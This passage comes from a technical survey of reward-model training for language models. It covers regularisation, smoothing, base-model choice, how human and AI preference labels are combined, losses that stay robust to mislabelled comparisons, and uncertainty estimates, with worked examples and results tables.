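where L_BT is the average of −log σ(Δ̂) over the comparisons, Δ̂ is the fitted gap of the chosen output over the rejected one, and a batch is the group of comparisons used in one training step. *RewardUQ* (2026) centres each pair separately with a penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two scores. This matters for ensembles, whose members could otherwise appear to disagree only because they use different zero points.

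Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. The ordinary version's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 on new prompts, but fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. The centred version agreed best with the gold model in all their tests of generalisation.

In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest centring penalty raised the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, from 47.8% to 55.7% on pairs with subtle differences, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. The overall score barely changed (70.1% and 70.0%). With a weaker penalty, a policy trained on the centred reward wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained on the ordinary reward, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%.

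Hong, Lee and colleagues attribute the benefits of centring to a limit on extreme scores. But under their formula, scores of +10 and −10 cancel out and incur no penalty. Centring does not directly limit the gap between two outputs' scores, so it cannot replace a prior, and it is still unclear why it helps on subtle pairs.

A margin m can either widen or limit the gap Δ̂ between the rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs. Replacing the usual loss with −log σ(Δ̂ − m) pushes the chosen output further ahead. Developers can set a larger m where a labeller marked a strong preference, which restores some of the information lost when labels record only which output was chosen. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ̂), instead stops widening the gap once it reaches m. If one output beats another in all three of their comparisons, the hinge loss gives a gap of exactly m, so the developer's choice of m effectively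 determines the result.

In tests by Hong, Lee and colleagues, the hinge loss sometimes beat the ordinary loss on responses from new models, but it never beat centring. The pushing version had inconsistent effects in Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. With 40,000 training pairs, it raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench, another test set for reward models, from 64.5 to 66.1, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.2 to 62.8.

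Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, select pairs instead of changing the loss. They train a first reward model, keep the pairs whose two responses it scores far apart, and train again on those pairs. They report better reward models and policies, consistent with the gains Gao, Alon and Metzler got by discarding pairs with small score gaps.

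### Early stopping and iterative data smoothing

Training raises the fitted gap gradually, so stopping early also keeps it finite. Suppose the gap starts at zero and follows the slope of the log-likelihood for three wins out of three. After training time t it satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + 3t.

At t = 0.76 the gap is 0.88, the same as with the standard normal prior. It grows to 3.3 at t = 10 and 5.7 at t = 100, so a model trained for too long becomes overconfident only slowly.

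Early stopping also helps with the example of A, B and C. Zhu and colleagues show that after one step from equal rewards, each output's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A has about 460 more wins than losses and C has one more, so A scores higher. However, this rule favours outputs that people compared often. An output with 600 wins and 400 losses would score higher than one with 90 wins and 10 losses.

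Zhu and colleagues proposed iterative data smoothing to keep this caution while training for longer. After each pass through the data, the method moves every label y towards the model's current prediction:

y_new = (1 − β)y + βσ(Δ̂).

Here β sets how fast the labels change. The reward model fits the observed win rate for a pair with many comparisons before that pair's label has changed much. When a pair has few comparisons, its label drifts to one half before the reward has changed much, so the fitted reward gap stays near zero.

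In tests on HH-RLHF prompts and replies, with labels simulated from a gold reward model, ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss of models trained with smoothing kept falling. Policies trained on the smoothed rewards also kept improving in gold reward after those trained on the ordinary rewards had begun to decline.

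The method still requires choosing when to stop. In the paper's own analysis, the only resting point for a pair of outputs is a reward gap of zero and a label of one half, so smoothing for long enough erases the preference. Most text pairs appear only once, so "many comparisons" has to mean many similar pairs, which the theory does not cover.

Developers still use early stopping, but they no longer always limit training to a single pass over the data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several recent reward models did well after two or more passes, and its own training runs use one, two or three. Developers can also save the model at intervals and keep the version that is most accurate on validation data, though this leaves fewer of the scarce labels for training.

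### Preserving what the language model has learned

A more drastic safeguard is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a small scoring layer on top. This leaves far fewer weights to estimate, but it relies on the existing features to represent what people care about. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle course. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, using rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

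Yang and colleagues let the whole network change but make it keep its ability to write text. The reward layer and the layer that predicts the next word share the same internal features, and training minimises

(1 − α)L_BT + αL_text.

The simplest version of the text loss, L_text, is the average of −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)), where π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the network generates the chosen output. Reward training starts with a random scoring layer, which can distort useful features before the layer has learned anything. The text loss limits this distortion and requires no extra labels.

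The table gives the percentage accuracy of their 2-billion-parameter models. The first test in each column comes from the same source as the training data, and the second is HHH-Alignment, a different set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Method | 40,000 pairs: same source / HHH | 400,000 pairs: same source / HHH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8 / 70.3 | 72.1 / 73.4 |
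| Frozen network | 63.9 / 68.6 | 63.8 / 66.4 |
| Margin | 69.6 / 69.8 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
| Text-generation loss | 71.5 / 78.7 | 73.2 / 79.8 |

Training the frozen network on ten times as much data did not improve it, so its features were the limiting factor. With the text loss, training on 40,000 pairs gave better results on HHH-Alignment than training on 400,000 pairs without it, and only slightly worse results on familiar data. In a further test, on 20,000 pairs with a quarter of the labels reversed, the gold reward of policies trained with the text loss stayed high, while most of the alternatives showed worse overoptimisation than before.

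An answer and its paraphrase should get nearly the same score because they mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (2025) therefore penalises a reward model for scoring them differently, using paraphrases written by another language model. On a difficult part of RewardBench, this roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by altering the inputs, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. A language model used as a judge preferred outputs produced using this reward model to those produced using an ordinarily trained one in up to 59% of cases.

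Changes to the loss have not reliably improved the strongest models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared a 27-billion-parameter reward model with several variants that use modified losses or other changes to the method. The original scored highest on average across a broad set of benchmarks, though they caution that this result covers only one model series.

### Why the starting model can matter more

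The starting model sets the initial estimate, and a penalty limits how far the labels can move it from there. Suppose the true gap is 3 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. After three wins out of three, the estimate is 2.28 if the prior is centred on 2, but only 0.88 if it is centred on 0. A strong penalty therefore causes little bias when the prior is centred near the true gap.

The choice of starting language model alone makes a large difference to a reward model's performance. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data (*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, 2025). Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model from Meta, with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3 to 14%.

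The starting model's stage of training also affects the reward model's score, and more prior training is not always better. A reward model that started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 72.9, while one that started from a version already trained to imitate good answers scored 84.2. Further alignment training before the reward training lowered the score by 3 to 5%.

Developers can also start from a model already trained on a very large number of preferences. The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs, most of which an AI labelled or checked. The table compares some of them with earlier models on seven benchmarks, and separately on one of real human preferences.

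| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than an earlier one about 40 times its size. *RewardUQ* trained the series further on other preference data. Methods that freeze the network benefited most, because its features already represented what people tend to prefer. This suggests that a few human labels might be enough to adapt such a model, but *RewardUQ* did not test that directly, since it used 62,000 to 273,000 pairs.

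### Learning a preference from examples in the prompt

A reward model can also adapt without any change to its weights. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model to read several example comparisons in its prompt, infer the standard behind them and apply it to a new pair. For each pair it returns a probability distribution over the win probability z instead of a single value. The training loss is

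−E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(distribution of z ‖ uniform distribution),

where N is the number of examples and E an average over the model's distribution. The second term is a prior under which every win probability is equally likely. With one example, the loss is lowest at a predicted win probability of (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 1 and 0.92 for λ = 0.1. As N grows, the penalty weakens and the limit approaches 1.

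The model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 65.7% with four and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same kind of data scored 70.2% without any examples. A handful of examples therefore could not replace training when the standard was conventional.

The advantage is flexibility. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest replies, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed reward model cannot do. When 30% of the examples were reversed, it reversed roughly 30% of its own choices. In a test on safety preferences with 32 examples, the prior reduced the average mismatch between these two percentages from 25 points to 10. But the model cannot distinguish mistakes from minority views among the reversed examples, and anyone who controls the examples can change what it rewards.

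### Combining human and AI labels

AI labels are so cheap that developers can collect millions, but they measure the AI's preferences, and the two may differ systematically. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and their own writing, for example. A small number of human labels can correct the difference. Suppose an AI labels N pairs, and people also label a random sample of n of them. Write ℓ_AI and ℓ_human for the loss of a reward function on the AI's label and on the human label. The corrected loss is

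(1/N) Σ ℓ_AI + (1/n) Σ (ℓ_human − ℓ_AI),

with the first sum over all N pairs and the second over the n pairs that people labelled. On average the AI terms cancel, leaving the loss on human labels. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two replies. The AI prefers it in 70% of 100,000 pairs. In a random 400 of these pairs, the AI prefers it 72% of the time and people 62%. The AI overstates the preference by 10 points on this sample, so subtracting 10 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

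How many human labels this saves depends on how well the AI predicts them. The savings below assume that humans and the AI each choose the longer reply about half the time, that AI labels are unlimited, and that the AI terms are weighted optimally.

| AI agrees with the human label | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |

Human inconsistency limits the savings. If two people agree 71% of the time because every pair has a gap of about 1.5, even an AI that always picked the better reply would match a human label only 82% of the time, so the method would still need 58% as many human labels as before. These figures are for a simple average, and the savings may be larger or smaller when fitting a whole reward model.

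Saving more human labelling requires trusting the AI on pairs that nobody checks, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did to build the Skywork data. In the first stage, people labelled a relatively small set of pairs under a strict protocol, with help from search engines and AI tools. Language models then labelled other pairs after seeing similar ones with human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. To find more data, they retrieved eight similar pairs for each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

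The second stage extended this to tens of millions of pairs without further human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough in a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the dataset without a new check. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, also helped select pairs. This is a useful safeguard because a mistake shared by the AI labels and the reward model trained on them would otherwise go unnoticed.

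Starting from such a model carries its mistakes into later work. Of the 20 highest-scoring reward models on the original RewardBench, 16 had the same base model or very similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A mistake in the prior also becomes harder to correct as the prior becomes more confident. Suppose AI labels have produced a normal prior centred on a gap of 2, but people's true gap is −1. It takes about nine typical human labels before the estimate favours the right output if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and about 35 if it is 0.5.

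## Training on labels that may be wrong

Regularisation treats right and wrong labels alike. Other methods account for flipped labels, either by adjusting the loss for an assumed flip rate or by trying to identify which labels are wrong.

### One pair and three losses

Suppose people choose the better of two outputs 80% of the time, so the true reward gap is log 4, or 1.39. If random errors then flip a fraction ε = 0.2 of the labels, the better output wins only 68% of the recorded comparisons (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8). Let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss, where Δ is the fitted reward of the recorded choice minus that of the other output. Even with unlimited labels, three losses give different fitted gaps.

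| Loss | Formula for one label | Fitted win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ(Δ) | 68% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) | 61% | 0.44 |
| Corrected | [(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε) | 80% | 1.39 |

Only the corrected loss undoes the effect of flipped labels. The ordinary loss fits the labels as recorded, including the flipped ones. Label smoothing counts each label as 80% of a vote for the recorded choice and 20% for the other output. On average, this has the same effect as flipping another fifth of the labels, so it moves the estimate further from the truth.

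All three losses still rank the better output first. On a single pair, the choice of loss affects only the size of the gap between the two rewards, but it can affect rankings when a reward model has to fit many pairs with the same weights.

### Deriving the corrected loss

The aim is a loss ℓ̃ that, averaged over possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the label that should have been recorded. If Δ is the fitted gap in favour of that correct label, this requires

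(1 − ε)ℓ̃(Δ) + εℓ̃(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ).

The same must hold when the correct label is the opposite one:

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−Δ) + εℓ̃(Δ) = ℓ(−Δ).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(−Δ) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε,

ℓ̃(Δ) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to DPO in 2024, and their version is called robust DPO (rDPO). *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) adapts the idea to the right-or-wrong rewards used in training on mathematics and code.

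Because ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ for the Bradley-Terry loss, label smoothing simplifies to ℓ(Δ) + εΔ and the corrected loss to ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore adds a term that increases with Δ, the margin by which the model favors the recorded choice, while the correction subtracts one.

### The price of removing the bias

The corrected loss has the same effect as replacing each label y, which is 1 or 0, with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). These replacement labels have the right average but lie further apart as ε grows. If q is the observed win rate, the variance of one label's pull on the estimate is

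q(1 − q) / (1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Labels 1 and 0 become | Variance of the pull | Standard error of the gap after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.13 and −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 1.75 and −0.75 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 3 and −2 | 6.16 | 1.55 |

For a single pair, this increase is exactly the loss of information caused by the flips, so no cleverer correction would avoid it.

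The correction also depends on a good guess of ε. With a guess of ε̂, the fitted win rate is (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). In the example, where q is 0.68, a guess of 10% gives a gap of 0.97, the true 20% gives 1.39, and 30% gives 2.94. At 32%, the fitted win rate reaches 100% and the gap becomes infinite. Overestimating ε therefore causes a larger error in the gap than underestimating it by the same amount.

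Votes on a single pair are not enough to estimate the flip rate ε. If one output wins 68% of the votes, its true win rate could equally be 68% with no flips or 80% with a flip rate of 20%. One way to estimate ε is to include pairs with an obvious answer. If the worse output wins 20% of the time on these pairs, the flip rate is probably about 20%.

### Why smoothing can still help

With ten labels on the example pair, the corrected loss gives no finite gap when one output wins eight or more times, which happens in about a third of samples. The smoothed estimate always lies between −1.39 and 1.39, but its typical error is large, at about 1.0.

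According to the large-sample formulas, smoothing and the correction do equally well at about 25 labels on this pair. With more labels, the bias of smoothing does more harm than the variance of the correction. Most text pairs have one label, but a reward model also learns from similar pairs, so it is hard to say whether a real dataset falls above or below this point. When smoothing helps, it does so by regularising the model, not by repairing the labels.

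### Putting the flips into the likelihood

Another option is to keep maximum likelihood and change the model of how labels arise. Under random flips, the probability of the recorded choice is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), so the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrive at this loss, apart from a constant, in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. It also gives the true gap of 1.39 in the running example, but it behaves very differently on individual labels. The table shows how the pull towards the recorded choice at ε = 0.2 varies with how strongly the model already favours that choice.

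| Loss | Model strongly disagrees (Δ = −4) | Model undecided (Δ = 0) | Model strongly agrees (Δ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Corrected | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Flips in the likelihood | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The corrected loss has its largest gradient on the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and it keeps widening the reward gap between the two options even when the model already predicts the label. Other labels have to balance out these effects, which takes a lot of data. If the likelihood instead includes the chance that a label was flipped, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect on the model.

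Wang and colleagues tested reward models on summaries and dialogues after reversing 0, 20 or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the datasets. A language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared that response with the language model's default response. These are the percentages of comparisons won by the reward model's pick.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B: 0 / 20 / 40% added flips | Dialogues, Qwen3 1.7B: 0 / 20 / 40% added flips |
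|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 |
| Label smoothing | 80.8 / 76.5 / 69.9 | 64.2 / 56.0 / 46.2 |
| Corrected | 77.3 / 77.7 / 68.6 | 65.7 / 62.5 / 52.1 |
| Flips in the likelihood | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 58.2 |

Smoothing made little difference, and the correction helped clearly only on the dialogues. The correction had a more striking effect on DPO. With the larger model and no added flips, ordinary DPO won 72.2% of comparisons on summaries, and robust DPO won 85.9%. Existing label errors may explain part of this improvement, but the correction also strengthens the training update from every pair, which could help even with perfect labels.

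Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate is safe with their loss. But the proof assumes that, without flips, the better output would win every comparison, so the correct reward gap is infinite. If the better output wins 80% of comparisons without any flips, and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the fitted gap is infinite instead of 1.39. The ranking is still right, but the size of the reward matters when a policy is trained to maximize reward minus a KL penalty.

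### A separate error term for each comparison

R3M, a method by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), needs no flip rate. It gives every comparison its own error term δ_i and minimises

−Σ log σ(Δ_i + δ_i) + λΣ|δ_i|.

A large δ_i lets the model explain a surprising choice without changing the reward. The penalty λ makes such explanations costly, so most error terms stay at exactly zero. Training alternates between two steps. With the rewards fixed, the best error term is

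δ_i = max(0, log[(1 − λ)/λ] − Δ_i).

With the error terms fixed, the reward model takes an ordinary training step on the shifted gaps. Together, these steps limit any label's pull to at most λ. At λ = 0.4, a label that contradicts a gap of 4 has a pull of 0.4 instead of 0.98.

In the running example, λ = 0.4 gives a gap of 1.46, close to the true 1.39. This is partly luck, since λ = 0.2 gives 2.26. If no labels are flipped and the better output wins its usual 80% of comparisons, λ = 0.4 gives 2.20, which is too high because the method treats part of the ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness as errors.

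Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M finds the true reward if the share of wrong labels shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A constant flip rate of 20% violates this condition. The method suits data with occasional gross errors better than data from generally careless labellers. Bukharin and colleagues also report more robust rewards in robot control and language generation under several kinds of corruption.

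### Filtering by loss

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely than others to be wrong. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed for robot control, uses this to filter labels while the robot learns.

Before people give any labels, the robot explores on its own and the reward model learns to predict the exploration bonus. Without this warm start, the reward model would begin with random scores, select labels badly and then train on them. Once labels arrive, RIME keeps those with a low loss, reverses those with an extremely high loss and ignores the rest. The threshold for keeping a label is lenient at first and becomes stricter.

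The threshold relies on every correct label having a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so the reversed label has a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.1 this bound is 2.35, which leaves a wide margin between right and wrong labels. The margin disappears at ρ = 0.69, where the model gives some correct label a probability of only 50%. Under Bradley-Terry, people sometimes choose the lower-reward output without any labelling error, and such a choice has the same loss as a flipped label. The filter therefore works best with labellers who are nearly consistent apart from random slips, such as the simulated labellers common in robot experiments.

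A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side to try to prevent this.

1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the pairs so that those with the widest score gaps in favour of the recorded choice come first.
2. In each batch, let each model select the pairs whose recorded choice it finds most probable. The share selected is 1 − ε, where ε is an estimate of the noise rate.
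3. Train each model on the pairs that the other selected.

The researchers reversed labels in HH-RLHF at random, then measured accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs and on RewardBench.

| Added flips | Ordinary model: HH-RLHF / RewardBench | Collaborative: HH-RLHF / RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1 / 66.5 | 72.4 / 77.6 |
| 20% | 66.5 / 65.8 | 70.4 / 76.2 |
| 40% | 60.0 / 64.4 | 61.1 / 74.4 |

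At a flip rate of 40%, the collaborative method gained ten points on RewardBench but only one on familiar data. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2%. On Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench with deceptively attractive wrong answers, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 34.9%, as expected if the filter removes difficult pairs along with mislabeled ones. Even with no added flips, label smoothing did better on Chat Hard (53.1%) than the collaborative method (48.0%).

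### Estimating how reliable each label is

A method can weight labels by the probability that they are right, instead of keeping or discarding them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this during training with *RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization). They assume that annotator k records the intended choice with a constant probability η_k, which is 1 minus the annotator's flip rate. The method goes through four steps for each batch.

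1. Calculate p, the probability of the recorded choice under the current model.
2. Calculate the probability that the label is right, w = pη_k / [pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)].
3. Update the model with the loss wℓ(Δ) + (1 − w)ℓ(−Δ).
4. Move η_k a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

Every annotator starts with η_k = 0.9, so w is 0.90 when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%, and 0.32 when it gives the choice only 5%. The pull in step 3 is w − p, which is positive whenever η_k is above one half, so the model still moves towards the recorded choice when w is low, only more slowly. Cao and colleagues instead describe the training direction as reversing for such labels. The pull is the same as with flips in the likelihood, except that RE-PO learns the flip rate instead of taking it as given.

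Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of η_k converge to the true reliabilities if the model already predicts the correct preferences perfectly. But in practice, the model learns from the same labels whose reliability it is used to estimate. To check the estimates, Cao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's choices as correct. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

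The main results come from data without added flips, where nobody knows the true rate of wrong labels. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Robust DPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

The seven-point gain for Mistral depends heavily on the starting reliability, which was set to 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the score was between 30.9 and 31.4, a gain of about three points. The datasets also lacked annotator identities, so the method estimated a single reliability for all annotators. MultiPref is a more natural test because it records which of 227 people gave each label. RE-PO raised the score there from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama.

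An annotator can be careful on short answers but careless on long ones, so Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary with the pair. They predict it by logistic regression from the length of the two responses, how improbable the language model finds their wording, and the rewards the model currently gives them. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the policy. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the policy toward the response that was labeled as worse.

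This flexibility brings back the problem of identifiability. If the better output wins 32% of recorded comparisons, the true win rate may be 32% with no flips, or 80% with a flip rate of 80%. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, so the answer depends on assuming that a few features predict where people make mistakes. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right policy if the flip rates are correct, and the right flip rates if the policy is correct, but neither proof covers the real situation, in which both are unknown.

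### Comparing labels on similar texts

If several similar answers are labelled "good" and one is labelled "bad", the "bad" label may be a mistake. SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, applies this idea using optimal transport, which matches one collection of items to another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. It works with "good" or "bad" labels on single responses, not with comparisons.

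1. Convert every prompt and response into a list of numbers with a language model that stays fixed.
2. Set the cost of matching recorded example i to the model's prediction for example j. It is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss of prediction j on label i.
3. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the data, where κ is 1 minus the estimated noise rate.
4. Train on the matched labels and give the others no weight.

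Matching a label that contradicts the predictions for all similar texts carries a high penalty, so the method usually leaves that label out. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies from example to example, but they tested the method by reversing labels at fixed rates. With 20% of both good and bad labels reversed, the method lowered the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. The best of 15 competing methods had errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 on these datasets. On HelpSteer, the method's error rose only from 0.056 with 5% of labels reversed to 0.063 with 20% reversed.

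A version that ignored similarity between texts, but could still leave labels unmatched, scored 0.065 on HelpSteer. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping labels that were hard to fit rather than from using similarity. Policies trained on the resulting rewards were somewhat safer. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

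Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors are systematic. If annotators consistently mark confident but false answers as good, these labels agree with one another, and the rare correct label stands out.

### Errors, rare cases and minority views

Every method that looks for bad labels treats surprise as evidence of error. How good this evidence is can be calculated. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, and the model is right, the probability that the label is a flip is

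ε(1 − p) / [ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p].

With a flip rate of 10%, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 3 has a 69% chance of being a flip. For a gap of 1, the chance is only 23%, so most labels that contradict the gap record what the person chose.

In the running example, people choose the better output in 80 of 100 comparisons and the worse one in 20. Label flips reverse 16 of the 80 votes and 4 of the 20, leaving 68 recorded votes for the better output and 32 for the worse. Half of those 32 are genuine. A filter that drops the 20 most surprising labels will therefore remove about ten flips and ten genuine choices. The remaining votes, 68 to 12, give a reward gap of 1.73, which is larger than the true gap of 1.39 even though the filter used the correct flip rate and its model ranked the outputs correctly.

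The arithmetic is the same if the 20 dissenters belong to a group that consistently wants something else. Deleting their votes makes the dataset look cleaner and the reward model more accurate on the majority's labels. This is a practical concern because, as reported earlier, most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 involve matters such as length and style, not faults in the responses.

In one pair that Zhang and colleagues' analysis marks as probably noisy, someone asks for a good place to hide evidence. The chosen response gives advice, and the rejected one refuses. The label looks wrong as a judgement about harmlessness, but it may be right as a judgement about helpfulness, which is how people judged many of the pairs in HH-RLHF. A high loss shows that a label is unusual but doesn't explain why.

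Correcting for random label flips makes matters worse when most labellers make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a fluent answer with a subtle error to a correct one. A correction that assumes 10% of labels were flipped at random raises the flawed answer's estimated win rate from 70% to 75%. A second reward model trained on the same data offers no protection, because it learns the same mistake.

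Real labeling mistakes are more common where the outputs are hard to tell apart, but experiments rarely test this pattern. Wang, Zhang, Pan and their colleagues all flip labels at fixed rates, so the flips fall on obvious pairs as often as on difficult ones. A flip on an obvious pair is easy to detect because it contradicts everything else the model has learned. In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, a method built to filter random flips did much worse on a running robot when the errors fell on clips with similar scores than when they were random, but it did better on a walking robot.

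Results without added flips are more relevant to real data, but harder to interpret. A robust loss also changes how fast and how far a model trains, and this alone may improve it. The tests have errors too, since the HH-RLHF test labels come from the same process as the training labels, and AI judges have their own biases. Experts could check a method more directly by re-examining a random sample of the labels it rejects and a sample of those it keeps. Cao and colleagues looked at individual labels that RE-PO gave very low confidence, and found some that ignored the prompt or favoured a clearly less plausible answer. These selected examples show that the method catches some real mistakes, but not how many correct labels it also gives low confidence.

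## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

An ordinary reward model returns one score for each output, whether its training data contained thousands of similar outputs or none. Some reward models also return a range of plausible rewards. This range should be narrow where the comparisons determine the reward well and wide elsewhere, so that it measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would reduce. Developers use these ranges to train policies more cautiously and to choose which comparisons to collect.

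### The range for a single pair

A prior and labels give a posterior, a probability distribution that shows how plausible each value of the gap Δ is given the labels. Regularisation uses only the posterior's highest point and ignores its width, which measures the remaining uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. For n labels on one pair and a normal prior with standard deviation s, the curvature is

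H = n · p(1 − p) + 1/s²,

where p is the fitted win probability. The labels contribute their Fisher information, and the prior contributes 1/s². The standard deviation of the gap is then 1/√H.

If one output wins all three comparisons and the reward gap has a standard normal prior, the most probable gap is 0.88. The curvature H at that point is 3 × 0.207 + 1 = 1.62, so the standard deviation is 0.79. Going two standard deviations either side gives a range from −0.69 to 2.45, or a win probability between 33% and 92%. Three unanimous labels therefore leave some doubt about which output is better. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the approximation is close here.

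### The range with many features

The same calculation works for a linear reward θ·φ(x, y). Let z_i be the difference between the two feature lists in comparison i, p_i the fitted probability of the recorded choice, and λ = 1/s². Differentiating the log-likelihood twice gives one term per comparison, and the prior adds λ times the identity matrix I:

H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ + λI.

The bell curve is centred on the most probable weights and has covariance matrix H⁻¹. If two new outputs differ by z in their features, the standard deviation of their reward gap is

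√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

In the earlier example of the invented summaries, the true weights are 1 for each main point covered and −2 for each false statement. Suppose that the two summaries in every recorded pair differ by one main point but have the same number of false statements, that the summary with the extra point wins 73% of the time, and that s is 1.

| Difference between two new summaries | Standard deviation after 100 comparisons | After 10,000 comparisons |
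|---|---|---|
| One main point | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| One false statement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One main point and one false statement | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Three false statements | 3.00 | 3.00 |

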